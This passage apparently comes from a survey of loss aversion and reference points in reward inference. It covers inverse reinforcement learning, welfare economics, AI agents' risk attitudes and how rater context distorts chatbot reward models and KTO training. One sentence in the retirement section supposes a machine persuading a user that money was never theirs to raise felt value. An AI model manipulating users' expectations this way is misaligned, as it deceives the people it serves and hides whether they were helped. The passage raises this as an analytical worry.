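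Other theories would separate values from loss aversion differently, given the same choices. In *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility with Dispersion and Attenuation*, Charles-Cadogan (2026) derives both the reference point and the loss-aversion index from the person's utility function. The index is a ratio of marginal utilities that grows as the outcomes spread farther apart, so a person has no single lambda to recover. An analyst would estimate two parameters for the curvature of utility and calculate the index from them. Charles-Cadogan contrasts this with Cautious Utility, a 2024 theory by Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, in which a person considers several utility functions and judges each gamble by the most pessimistic one. This produces loss aversion without a loss-aversion parameter. A learner built on Cautious Utility would attribute a refused coin toss to uncertainty about how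 to trade one outcome against another. These results are theoretical, and Charles-Cadogan says the new theory is unique only within a restricted class of models.

### Finding the reference point in people's choices

Most economic theory of reference dependence assumes that the analyst observes the reference point. Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2015), in *Revealed (P)Reference Theory*, derive it from people's choices. They start from the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP). In its simplest form, someone who picks A when B is also available should not pick B from another set that includes A. Anyone who chooses by a fixed ranking without ties obeys this rule.

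The attraction effect is a common violation of WARP. Suppose a shopper picks a cheap phone over a better, more expensive one. The shop then adds a third phone that costs as much as the better one but is worse than it, and the shopper now picks the better phone. A learner that assumes one fixed ranking has to treat one of the two choices as an error. Ok and colleagues relax WARP to allow such patterns and prove that people who satisfy the weaker conditions choose as though one of the alternatives served as a reference. Their theory also describes how people choose given that reference.

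In a related theory, Lim (2019) takes the reference to be whichever available alternative comes first in a fixed order. The reference then determines the person's preference parameters, such as attitude to risk. If the order put the safest option first, for instance, adding a sure amount to a choice between two gambles could change which gamble the person prefers. Economists have mostly studied violations of WARP separately from violations of expected utility such as the Allais paradox (Lim, 2021), but in Lim's theory a change of reference causes both.

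A learner could use these theories by looking for options that change a person's choice among the others. That would work for a shop that varies its stock, but not for the coin toss, because both frames offer the same two options in terms of final outcomes. The reference point in the loss frame comes from the 100 dollars the person has just received, so the learner needs a record of what happened before the choice. The same is true of a reference point that comes from expectations or personal goals.

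### Estimating the bias when the reward is known

Engineers have made more progress on a narrower problem, in which the learner already knows the reward and estimates only how the person responds to gains and losses. Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, model the person as someone who learns the value of each action by trial and error. After each step, the person calculates a temporal difference, which measures how much better or worse the step turned out than expected:

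y = reward + γ × (value of the best next action) − (expected value of the action taken)

An ordinary learner adjusts its estimate of an action's value in proportion to the prediction error, the difference between the outcome and what it expected. In Ratliff and Mazumdar's model, the person first passes this error through prospect theory's value function, so a disappointment changes the estimate more than an equally large pleasant surprise.

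The value of an action stops changing when its felt surprises average out to zero. Take the gain-frame coin toss for 250 dollars or nothing, with a lambda of 2 and no diminishing sensitivity. The value z settles where

0.5 × (250 − z) = 0.5 × 2 × z

so z is about 83. That is less than the sure 100, so the person refuses the toss. In the loss frame, where the toss wins 150 or loses 100, z settles at about −17, and the person refuses again. The toss trails the alternative by the same 17 in both frames, because subtracting 100 from every outcome also subtracts 100 from what the person expects. This model therefore describes a person who is loss-averse but immune to framing, and it couldn't explain the person who accepts one toss and refuses the other. It also predicts no distortion when outcomes are certain, since nothing then comes as a surprise.

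The algorithm starts with a guess for the parameters of the value function, which are the weights on gains and losses and the two exponents. It computes the action values, converts them into choice probabilities with the Boltzmann rule, and measures how well these match the observed choices. Ratliff and Mazumdar prove that a second iterative calculation gives how the action values change with each parameter (the gradient). The algorithm adjusts the parameters in the direction that improves the match, and repeats until the improvement is negligible. Because it can get stuck on a poor answer, Ratliff and Mazumdar ran it from five random starting points and kept the best result. They also smoothed the value function near the reference point, where the original is infinitely steep.

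They tested the method on two simulated problems. In the gridworld, a person moves across squares that carry small rewards and penalties, towards a final square worth +1 or −1, and 7 percent of moves go in the wrong direction. The ride-sharing problem uses surge prices and travel times from Washington, D.C. A simulated passenger repeatedly decides whether to take a ride at the current price or wait, and must take one at the end if still waiting. The error is the average distance between the true and fitted choice probabilities, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

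| Problem | Simulated person's value function | Fitted value function | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | Prospect theory | Prospect theory | 0.015 to 0.047 |
| Gridworld | Smoothed prospect theory | Smoothed prospect theory | 0.010 to 0.013 |
| Gridworld | Exponential | Exponential | 0.0003 to 0.0022 |
| Gridworld, more data | Prospect theory, losses weighted double | Prospect theory, original or smoothed | 0.015 |
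| Gridworld, more data | Prospect theory, losses weighted double | Exponential | 0.054 |
| Ride-sharing | Prospect theory | Prospect theory | 0.006 to 0.013 |
| Ride-sharing | Prospect theory | Smoothed prospect theory | 0.007 to 0.011 |
| Ride-sharing | Exponential | Exponential | 0.0009 to 0.0014 |

These errors are small, but they measure only how closely the fitted model reproduces behaviour. The exponential function has no loss-aversion parameter, yet when Ratliff and Mazumdar fitted it to a loss-averse person, it reproduced that person's most likely path through the grid. A good match is therefore weak evidence that the fitted value function is the right one. They made the comparison in the same grid that produced the data, so it doesn't test whether the fit would hold in a different environment. The ride-sharing errors in the table come from passengers who weighted gains and losses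 equally. For loss-averse passengers, Ratliff and Mazumdar plotted the choice probabilities and describe the fitted ones as very close to the true ones.

They gave the learner the true reward in both problems and set the reference point to zero for both the person and the learner. These choices remove the difficulty that matters most for reward inference. The journal version, by Ratliff and Mazumdar (2019), which tests only the gridworld, describes the method as recovering prospect-theory value functions. The method estimates how a person with known rewards responds to surprises, but it doesn't infer what the person wants.

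### Learning utilities from demonstrations

In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) divide the task into three problems: learning the utility function given the reward, learning the reward given the utility function, and learning both. They solve a version of the first and describe the third as the most interesting and challenging.

In their model, a person maximises the expected utility of the total reward over a whole sequence. The same person may then act differently in the same state, depending on how much they have already earned. Their example is a choice between a safe 50 euros and a gamble that sometimes pays 150 and sometimes nothing. They expect most people to gamble after earning 1,000 euros, but to take the safe 50 if they have earned nothing.

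Fifteen members of the researchers' laboratory said what they would do in a small five-step problem with monetary rewards. Ten gave answers that depended on their earnings so far, which standard IRL models can't represent. The sample is tiny, and the result doesn't show why earnings mattered. A reference point that moves with earnings would also produce this pattern.

Even when the reward is known, a person's behaviour in one environment doesn't determine their utility function. Suppose a person prefers a sure 100 euros to an even chance of 250. If the utility of 250 is 1 and the utility of nothing is 0, the utility of 100 must be at least 0.5, but it could be 0.6 or 0.9. At a 70 percent chance of winning, the person would take the gamble if that utility were 0.6 but refuse it if it were 0.9. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, in general, two utility functions can explain the same behaviour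 equally well and still lead to entirely different plans when either the transition probabilities or the reward changes. Swapping one for the other can also cause large errors when a machine imitates the person or evaluates a plan on their behalf.

Observing the person in more environments reduces the ambiguity. If the learner saw the person's best plans under every possible reward and set of transition probabilities, it could identify the utility function exactly. Nobody could collect that much data, but the theorem shows that observing varied situations is more useful than observing one repeatedly. The accompanying algorithms accept data from several environments and find utility functions that fit all of them approximately.

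This doesn't yet separate reward from loss aversion. The utility function depends only on the total, so it treats the two frames of the coin toss as the same choice. It also has no effect when outcomes are certain, so it can't explain why the loss-averse delivery driver takes the worse of two predictable routes.

### Learning the bias from data

A designer who doesn't know which bias people have could let the learner infer it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tries this with a neural network that predicts what a person will do from a map and a reward function. After training, the learner holds the network fixed and searches for the reward function that best explains the person's behaviour on a new map.

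Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules this out without further assumptions, so Shah and colleagues assumed that the person plans in the same way on similar tasks. One version of their learner trains its network on 7,000 tasks where the person's reward is given, then infers the reward on 1,000 others. The other version is given no rewards, so Shah and colleagues also assumed that the person is close to optimal. This version first trains the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

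They tested both on 14-by-14 grids with seven squares that carry rewards or penalties. The 12 simulated people included optimal planners, short-sighted planners, impatient planners, and planners who over- or underestimated the chance that a move would go wrong, each with and without Boltzmann noise. The main score is the true reward that a perfect planner earns by following the inferred reward, as a share of the maximum possible.

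| Learner | True reward earned, average over all 12 people | Accuracy in predicting the optimal person's moves on new maps |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes the person is optimal | 67% | 61% |
| Assumes Boltzmann choice | 80% | 60% |
| Learns the bias from tasks with known rewards | 90% | 62% |
| Learns the bias, starting from a perfect planner | 86% | 64% |
| Learns the bias with no such start | 3% | 72% |

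Learning the bias beat both fixed assumptions on average. The learner in the last row, which had no normative assumption, predicted the optimal person's moves best but inferred an almost worthless reward. Its score was about 3 percent for each of the 12 people, which suggests that its network had learned to predict behaviour without using the reward, as with the person in the earlier table who wants nothing and follows fixed habits.

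The neural network also planned imperfectly, which reduced performance more than learning the biases improved it. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact model of an optimal person, acting on the inferred reward achieved 98 percent of the maximum for that person, compared with 87 and 86 percent for the two learned versions. But the exact model achieved only 9 percent when the same person made Boltzmann errors. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, learners would need a compromise between learning from data and building in known biases. All the people in their experiments were simulated, and none was loss-averse.

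The version that starts from a perfect planner probably couldn't separate loss aversion from reward. A loss-averse planner behaves like an optimal one with larger penalties, so the learner could fit the behaviour without changing its network and would put the extra weight on losses into the reward. The version trained on tasks with known rewards has a better chance, because on those tasks it would see that the person avoids a penalty of 1 as though it were 2.

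That version needs tasks where the designer knows what the person wants. Points or money are the obvious choice, but it is a normative assumption that losing a dollar is exactly as bad as gaining one is good. The bias also has to carry over from these tasks to the others, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption because people may use different rules of thumb for different kinds of task. In the San Diego transcription experiment, people's lambdas in lotteries were almost uncorrelated with their lambdas in paid work, which is a reason to doubt that loss aversion carries over.

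## Is loss aversion a mistake to remove or part of what people want?

A learner that has estimated a person's lambda still has to decide how to use it. The person with a lambda of 2 accepts the coin toss in the gain frame and refuses it in the loss frame, although the possible amounts of money are the same. How a machine should choose for this person depends on whether the refusal is a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that more observation won't settle that question.

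Economists and philosophers have defended four views of loss aversion, which lead to different instructions for the machine:

| View of loss aversion | Gain frame | Loss frame |
|---|---|---|
| It is a bias to remove | Accept the toss | Accept the toss |
| It is part of what the person wants | Accept the toss | Refuse the toss |
| Only choices that agree across frames count | No instruction | No instruction |
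| The person may have no preference apart from the frame | Ask the person | Ask the person |

### Removing it

Bleichrodt and colleagues think an adviser should remove loss aversion. Because they take expected utility as the right standard, they blame contradictory answers on the method of measuring the client's values. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden oppose this approach in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), but illustrate it with a physician who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The physician has the patient's answers to an earlier survey about health risks, but the answers are inconsistent and the patient can't reconsider them. Correcting the answers for loss aversion and distorted probabilities gives the physician a single ranking of the treatments.

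This is a good argument for consistency, but consistency doesn't require a lambda of 1. A physician who always measured losses from the same level of health and counted them double would also rank the treatments the same way under every description. To justify removing the extra weight, we would also need to argue that it doesn't correspond to anything the patient cares about.

Studies of how losses feel offer a reason to treat loss aversion as a mistake. Kermer and colleagues (2006), in *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error*, ran two studies in which people predicted that losses in a gambling task would affect them more than equal gains. When they gambled, the losses hurt less than predicted. They had underestimated how readily they would explain a loss away and overestimated how long they would dwell on it.

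Merkle (2019), in *Financial Loss Aversion Illusion*, found a similar gap among customers of a large British bank, who rated their expected and past investment returns between 2008 and 2010. They reacted about 2.2 times as strongly to a negative expected return as to a positive one, but only about 1.2 times as strongly to returns they had already experienced. Suppose such a person is offered a coin toss that wins 150 dollars or loses 100. With a lambda of 2.2, the toss is worth −35, so they refuse it. With a lambda of 1.2, it is worth +15, so on average they would have felt better if they had accepted. Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018) also report, in a review, that people's happiness after a gain or a loss is unrelated to how loss-averse they were when they chose. A lambda estimated from someone's choices may therefore be a poor guide to how much they would suffer from a loss.

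But this evidence supports reducing lambda more clearly than removing it. An experienced lambda of 1.2 is still above 1, and Merkle considers loss aversion a legitimate part of people's preferences, even though forecasting errors inflate it. People can also want things other than good feelings. Someone may refuse to gamble with their mother's ring even though they know they would get over losing it. Reports of happiness also have framing problems. Infante and colleagues point out that people's judgments of their lives depend on what they happen to be thinking about.

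### Keeping it

If losses hurt people, a machine that ignores this leaves out something they care about. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, a buyer who expected shoes and goes home without them is worse off than she would be if only her final possessions and money mattered. Respect for people's own choices is another reason to keep loss aversion. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite the economists Harrison and Ross, who say that concern about paternalism is the main reason many welfare economists prefer to judge welfare by the utilities that fit people's behaviour, even when these violate expected utility theory.

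Reck and Seibold (2026), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, write the disagreement as a formula:

welfare = ordinary value + π × gain-loss value

Here π is 0 if reference dependence is a bias and 1 if it is a genuine preference. They treat π as a moral judgment that a policymaker has to make, and ask which policies depend on it. Their main example is retirement in Germany, where many workers retire at exactly the official "normal" retirement age. Financial incentives don't explain this, but the workers may be treating the official age as a reference point and retiring later as a loss of leisure.

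In a simplified example of the argument, a worker gets an ordinary value of 10x − x²/2 from retiring x years before age 70 and loses 6 in earnings for each of those years. Without loss aversion, the worker would retire at 66. With loss aversion, each year of work beyond the normal retirement age also feels like a loss of 2.

| Normal retirement age | Worker retires at | Welfare if π = 0 | Welfare if π = 1 |
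|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 64 | 6 | 4 |
| 65 | 65 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 66 | 66 | 8 | 8 |

Raising the normal age from 63 to 66 helps the worker whatever the value of π, because the worker makes a better choice if the loss is a bias and no longer feels the loss if it is real.

Paying people to retire later, by contrast, can raise or lower welfare depending on π. Suppose the normal age stays at 63 and the government pays the worker 2 for each year of delay, so the worker retires at 66. Counting the cost to taxpayers, welfare rises from 6 to 8 if π is 0, but falls from 4 to 2 if π is 1, because the worker gives up three years of expected leisure. A policymaker can therefore sometimes choose a good reference point without settling whether loss aversion is a bias, but can't choose a good incentive that way. The conclusion about reference points assumes that there is no diminishing sensitivity and, in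 this simple form, that people feel losses of leisure but not of income.

Reck and Seibold acknowledge in their 2023 working paper that if loss aversion is kept, their simple model, taken at face value, implies that the government should set the normal retirement age as high as possible. They give several reasons to doubt this, including that people may also have a reference point for income and that an extreme official age might not be credible. A machine that served its user's felt gains and losses would have a similar incentive to keep the user's expectations low. It could persuade the person with the coin toss that the 100 dollars was never theirs, which would move them into the gain frame and make the toss acceptable. Because this would raise the person's gain-loss value, a designer can't use that value to tell whether the machine has helped or manipulated them.

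The evidence on feelings also weakens the argument for keeping loss aversion on the grounds that losses hurt. That argument justifies counting a loss only as heavily as the person will feel it. If the person chooses with a lambda of 2 but would experience the loss with a lambda of 1.2, the toss has a felt value of 75 − 60 = 15 in the loss frame, so the machine should accept it.

### Counting only the choices that agree

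The economists Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond revealed preference*, look for a standard that never overrules a person's choices. Roughly, they rank option x above option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, regardless of the wording of the question, the order of the menu, or any other circumstance that an observer considers irrelevant to the person's welfare. Bernheim explains that this approach defines welfare by choice, not by well-being or underlying goals. It therefore requires no estimate of lambda and no ratings of happiness.

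The standard does not rank these two options, because the person accepts the coin toss in one frame and refuses it in the other. It does rank other gambles. Suppose the toss pays a prize or nothing, and the alternative is still the sure 100 dollars. With a lambda of 2, the person accepts the toss in the gain frame if the prize is above 200 dollars, and in the loss frame if it is above 300. The machine should therefore accept any toss with a prize above 300 dollars and refuse any with a prize below 200. The standard gives no instruction for prizes between 200 and 300 dollars.

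Bernheim and Rangel suggest shrinking such gaps by discarding choices people made when they couldn't pay attention or process the information properly. Neither frame of the toss clearly gives a reason to discard choices, since a person can understand both descriptions and still respond to them differently. For any gap this doesn't close, Bernheim and Rangel advise a planner "to live with whatever ambiguity remains".

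The word "never" would also be a problem for a reward learner. Under Boltzmann choice, every option has some chance of being picked, so no option is unambiguously better than another by this standard. The learner would have to separate noise from preference before applying the standard.

*Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2020) addresses two other weaknesses of the standard. Observers usually see each person in only one frame, so they can't tell whose choices would change. The standard also gives no guidance on the people whose choices do change, who are the people a framing decision affects. Goldin and Reck's 2018 working paper gives the example of a company that asks to use its customers' data. Suppose 40 percent of customers agree when they have to opt in, and 65 percent when they have to opt out.

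The 40 percent who opt in and the 35 percent who opt out have both gone against the default. If a default only pushes people towards itself, these customers would have made the same choice under the other default. So 75 percent of customers choose consistently, and 40/75, or 53 percent, of those prefer to share their data. The other 25 percent follow the default, so we can't tell from their choices what they prefer. Between 40 and 65 percent of all customers therefore prefer to share their data.

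The same calculation works for Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, if their two groups of students were comparable. In the loss frame 22 percent chose the sure programme, and in the gain frame 28 percent chose the gamble, so about half of the students would have chosen the same programme in both frames. Of that half, 44 percent preferred the sure programme. Among all the students, the share who preferred it lies between 22 and 72 percent, a range too wide to show which programme most of them preferred.

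The method rests on four assumptions, and loss aversion can break each of them:

| Assumption | What it requires | How it could fail for the coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Frame separability | The frame doesn't change which option a person prefers | Losing money they are used to having really is worse for them |
| Frame exogeneity | The people in each frame would make the same choices on average | People who have just received 100 dollars differ from those who haven't |
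| Consistency principle | Anyone who picks the same option in both frames prefers it | Someone whose reference point is always the sure amount refuses both times out of loss aversion |
| Frame monotonicity | The frame pushes everyone in the same direction | Gain-seeking people like the toss more in the loss frame |

Frame separability is the most important assumption because it settles in advance whether losses matter. Goldin and Reck explain it with a person who picks ice cream in summer and hot chocolate in winter. The season changes what the person prefers, so it isn't a frame. Someone who thinks losses are genuinely worse would say that a reference point isn't a frame either, for the same reason. Bernheim and Rangel's standard depends on a similar judgment about which circumstances are irrelevant.

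Monotonicity is doubtful because a sizeable minority of people are probably gain-seeking. Suppose the toss pays only 190 dollars or nothing. A person with a lambda of 0.8 refuses it in the gain frame, where it is worth 95 and the sure option is worth 100. In the loss frame the toss is worth 45 − 40 = 5, so they accept. A person with a lambda of 2 refuses it in both frames, and the calculation can't distinguish the two people. Without monotonicity, the bounds for the data-sharing example widen from 40–65 percent to 5–100 percent.

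To infer the preferences of people whose choices change with the frame, Goldin and Reck suggest comparing them with similar people who choose consistently. They also suggest studying something that makes people more susceptible to a frame without changing what they prefer, such as having to memorise a 10-digit number. Assuming that the two groups have the same preferences can mislead. When Goldin and Reck applied their methods to pension plans, employees who were more sensitive to the default were also more likely to prefer enrolling.

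Among people who want dollars, those with a lambda below 1.5 accept the toss in both frames, and those with a higher lambda change their answer with the frame. A machine that copies the consistent group's choices will accept the toss for everyone, which amounts to treating loss aversion as a bias.

### Is there a preference underneath the frame?

The arguments for removing loss aversion assume that people have a settled preference that the frame distorts. Infante and colleagues doubt this. They discuss the mug experiment, in which sellers valued a mug at a median of $7.12 and choosers at $3.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to value it so much more, but the gap doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

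Infante and colleagues argue that economists who correct people's choices picture a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that prevents it from acting on them. They object that nobody has explained what reasoning would give the inner agent those preferences. To test whether better reasoning is enough, they imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and knowledge of every published fact, but is otherwise like an ordinary man called Joe. In a cafeteria, Joe is more likely to choose cream cake when it is prominently displayed. SuperReasoner's extra abilities don't guarantee that the display would affect him less, because wanting the cake more when it is in view isn't an error of logic, memory or willpower.

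SuperReasoner could respond to the coin toss in the same way. He would see that the two frames lead to the same amounts of money and that the toss is worth 25 dollars more on average, but he could still mind losing the 100 dollars he has just received.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are mistakes. When energy companies sell identical electricity at different prices, a customer who picks the more expensive tariff makes a mistake, because the tariffs have an objective ranking. The Danish drivers who chose a slower and more expensive trip probably made the same kind of mistake. The options in the coin toss have no such ranking unless the observer first decides that only dollars matter.

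One reply is that correcting preferences doesn't require an inner agent. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, distinguishes rationality as a way of reasoning from rationality as a set of requirements on how preferences fit together, and argues that the second can explain what a corrected preference is without supposing there is a perfect reasoner inside the person. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose 2012 book Infante and colleagues criticise, describes a preference as a judgment that takes account of everything the person considers relevant. People can get such a judgment wrong, for example if wording sways them when they think it shouldn't matter.

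Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, also denies that the idea requires an inner agent. She treats corrected preferences as the ones a person ought to have, given their underlying desires and commitments. But she argues that those desires and commitments may not determine a single set of preferences. Rationality may require people to make their preferences consistent without specifying which consistent set to adopt.

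Thoma's example for risk is the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain 250 million euros to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of 250 million, a 10 percent chance of 1.25 billion and a 1 percent chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10 percent chance of 1.25 billion to an 11 percent chance of 250 million. This pair of preferences violates expected utility theory. A person can become consistent by taking the gamble in the first case, which is bolder, or the 11 percent chance in the second, which is more cautious. Thoma suspects that often no fact about the person settles which correction reflects their real attitude to risk.

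The person with the coin toss is in a similar position. They can become consistent by either accepting or refusing in both frames. If their desires favour neither, a machine that accepts on their behalf has picked an attitude for them. Thoma notes that Bernheim and Rangel's approach avoids this problem because it allows options to have no ranking.

Her argument doesn't apply to everyone. Some inconsistent choices are misjudgments by people with a clear goal. A trader who cares only about yearly profit but refuses the toss in the loss frame has made a mistake by their own standards.

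In the uncertain cases, a machine could show the person both descriptions and ask them to settle on one answer. Bleichrodt and colleagues expect such a conversation to remove errors from the client's answers, but on Thoma's account the client may be forming a preference for the first time. The order in which the machine presents the descriptions could then influence the result, and there would be no earlier preference to check it against.

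### Should an AI agent copy its user's attitude to risk?

Designers of AI agents, systems that take complex actions with little supervision, have to answer a version of this question. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish agents that act as their user's proxy from agents that work as off-the-shelf tools. A proxy should copy its user's attitude to risk. For example, an assistant that sends emails and arranges meetings in the user's name is a proxy, since other people will take its decisions as the user's own. A tool's attitude to risk should be set, or at least limited, by its developer to produce good outcomes, though Clatterbuck and colleagues think it less clear what that attitude should be.

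They also take from Thoma's earlier work three rules for anyone who takes risks on another person's behalf. Under the deferential rule, the agent adopts the client's attitude to risk as far as possible. Under the required rule, it follows a fixed standard regardless of the client's attitude. Under the permissive rule, it may use any reasonable attitude, including its own or a compromise.

A deferential agent refuses the coin toss in the loss frame. An agent that follows the required rule accepts it if the standard is to maximise expected dollars. The philosopher Lara Buchak instead proposes adopting the most cautious reasonable attitude when a client's attitudes are unknown. An agent that followed this standard might refuse the toss even in the gain frame.

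The best rule depends partly on why people are cautious. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a cautious saver whose financial adviser secretly makes a reckless bet with the retirement fund, wins, and leaves the saver slightly richer than a safe investment would have. If caution is only the saver's strategy for getting money, the saver has lost nothing. If the saver also values not having their money put at risk, the bet harmed them even though it paid off. The first case suits an agent that follows its own strategy, and the second calls for deference to the saver.

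Deference can also work against the user. A saver who picks the safe option for every investment will very probably retire with much less than one who accepts some risk, and the same cautious person may be anxious about having too little at retirement. The agent then has to decide which worry to defer to. The same difficulty arises when someone with a lambda of 2 refuses one coin toss but accepts a package of three. Some attitudes are also too reckless to copy. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of a driver who likes to go 30 miles an hour over the speed limit, whose preference a self-driving car shouldn't adopt.

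Thoma (2026) raises a more basic difficulty, which is that an agent can't defer to an attitude the user hasn't formed. The agent may need to ask the user before it acts, which makes delegating the decision less useful.

A designer who can't decide whether loss aversion is a bias could give each possibility a probability. Let q be the probability that it is part of what the person wants. In the loss frame, accepting the toss is worth 25 if loss aversion is a bias and 75 − 50 × lambda if it isn't, so the average is

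25 − 50 × q × (lambda − 1)

This is the value the toss would have for someone with a lambda of 1 + q × (lambda − 1). For a person with a lambda of 2, the agent should accept if q is below one half. For a person with a lambda of 1.31, the agent should accept whatever q is, so the designer doesn't need to settle the question for that person and that toss. The calculation assumes that felt losses and dollars belong on the same scale. The person's choices also don't help the designer choose q.

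## Does this affect language models trained on human preferences?

Chatbot developers infer a reward function from people's ratings of answers, so a rater's reference point can distort it. The reward model usually receives only the prompt, the answers and the rating. If the rating also depends on which answer the rater read first, which answers they had just rated or how good an answer they expected, those factors affect the learned reward too. There is some evidence that ratings depend on context, but it doesn't show how much loss aversion contributes.

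### Where a reference point could enter a rating

The most obvious reference point is the other answer on the screen. Suppose answer A is worth 3 more to the rater for its accuracy, and answer B is worth 4 more for its clarity, so B is better by 1. A rater with a lambda of 2 who reads A first and treats it as the reference point sees B as a gain of 4 and a loss of 3, worth 4 − 2 × 3 = −2, so they prefer A. If they read B first, A is worth 3 − 2 × 4 = −5, so they prefer B.

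With β at 0.5, raters choose B 27 percent of the time when A comes first and 92 percent of the time when B comes first. If A always comes first, the learner wrongly ranks A above B. Randomizing the order removes most of this error, because raters then choose B 60 percent of the time, close to the 62 percent expected without loss aversion.

Raters who judge each answer against the other don't distort the ranking. A is then worth −5 and B −2, so B leads by 3 instead of 1. Every gap grows by the same factor, 1 + lambda, which has the same effect as a higher β.

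Expectations matter more when raters score one answer at a time. A rater used to answers of quality 4 may give a thumbs-up to an answer of quality 6, while a rater used to quality 8 may give it a thumbs-down. This requires a reference point but no loss aversion. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu et al., 2024) suggests that raters give too much weight to the answers they have rated recently, but doesn't test this.

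Raters' expectations can also reverse which answer they prefer if they can't check whether an answer is right, because a bold answer is then a gamble. Suppose a cautious answer has a quality of 6, and a bold answer has an even chance of 10 or 3, which averages 6.5. A rater with a lambda of 2 who expects a quality of 3 values the bold answer at 3.5 and the cautious one at 3. If the same rater expects 6, the bold answer is worth −1 to them and the cautious one 0, so they prefer the cautious answer.

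### Do real ratings depend on context?

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, tested whether a single score per model can explain people's votes on Chatbot Arena, where they compare the answers of two language models. If A beats B by 0.5 in log-odds and B beats C by 0.5, single scores require A to beat C by 1. Across 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models, departures from this rule made up 4.2 percent of the variation in log-odds, compared with 2.5 percent expected from random noise (p = 0.008).

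The misfit is small, and it weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). It could also arise because the votes come from different people asking different questions. The test also does not detect loss aversion itself. A rater with a fixed reference point gives each answer a single value, so their votes fit the rule however loss-averse they are.

Xing also analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. Looking at one bar for an extra second was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, about as much as one full step of quality. However, people may have looked longer at a bar because they already favoured it, and judging angles is very different from judging text.

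Siththaranjan and colleagues give the clearest example of context changing a learned reward. They trained reward models on a public set of human ratings in which some raters chose the more helpful reply and others chose the more harmless one. They then tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. The model trained only on the helpfulness ratings preferred the harmful reply for 52.4 percent of these prompts, and the model trained only on the harmlessness ratings did so for 3.7 percent. A model trained on both sets of ratings, with no record of which question each rater had answered, did so for 25.1 percent.

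The context in that experiment was the rater's instructions, not a reference point. None of these three data sets isolates loss aversion, nor do the experiments on the training methods that draw on prospect theory, regret or limited attention.

### How a reward model combines different reference points

Siththaranjan and colleagues' theorem implies that a reward model trained without the rater's reference point ranks answers by Borda count, the average rate at which raters prefer an answer to each of the others. The ranking can therefore depend on which answers the developers include, even if they compare every pair equally often, as the theorem assumes.

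Suppose 40 percent of raters expect a quality of 3 and 60 percent expect 6. The developers add a padded copy of the bold answer that is 0.2 worse than the original, whether or not the answer is right. For simplicity, assume raters always choose the answer they value more.

| Answer | Value if the rater expects 3 | Value if the rater expects 6 | Average share of comparisons won, without the padded copy | Average share won, with the padded copy |
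|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 3 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| Bold | 3.5 | −1 | 40% | 70% |
| Bold, padded | 3.2 | −1.3 | not included | 20% |

Adding the padded copy of the bold answer makes the learner rank the bold answer first instead of the cautious one, although no rater has changed their mind. This happens because every rater prefers the bold answer to its padded version. A padded copy of the cautious answer would instead widen the cautious answer's lead to 80 percent against 40.

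The cautious answer beats each of the others in a direct comparison, so most voting rules that compare options in pairs would choose it. The Borda count can fail to choose such an option, which *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists as a known weakness. The paper also cites Dai and Fleisig's objection that the comparison with voting is limited. An election has a fixed list of candidates, but a language model can write a vast number of answers, and developers keep changing the model as they collect ratings.

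Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a partial remedy, distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. A wide range suggests that something outside the data affects the ratings. In one version, the answers explained 89 percent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness ratings and 77 percent for the harmlessness ratings, but only 53 percent when the researchers mixed the two.

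They then chose replies by the bottom 1 percent of each range, which favours replies that score acceptably in almost every context. With the better of the two versions, this cut the rate of preferring harmful replies to 13.4 percent. The same method could choose worse answers when the reference point is unrecorded. The bold answer's range extends down to −1 and the cautious answer's only to 0, so the method would probably choose the cautious answer, although it is worse on average. The range also doesn't show whether the ratings differ because of expectations, tastes or instructions.

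### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

Ethayarajh and colleagues used prospect theory to design a training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). Its data are answers that someone has labelled good or bad, with no need for pairs. The training objective uses these formulas:

r = log(probability of the answer now / its probability under the original model)
z = average of r over the answers the model would now give
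value of a good answer = λ_D × σ(β × (r − z))
value of a bad answer = λ_U × σ(β × (z − r))

Here σ(x) is 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the model to increase these values. The logarithm r corresponds to money in prospect theory, and z is the reference point.

Suppose training has doubled the probability of a good answer, so r is 0.69. With β and both weights at 1, the answer's value is 0.62 if z is 0.2, but only 0.5, the same as before training, if z has also risen to 0.69. Making a good answer more probable therefore doesn't raise its value if the model's answers in general have drifted from the original model by the same amount.

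This reference point describes the model's own answers, not what a rater saw or expected. Computing z exactly would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts. They show that direct preference optimization (DPO), an earlier method that trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model, fits the same framework, with the rejected answer as its reference point.

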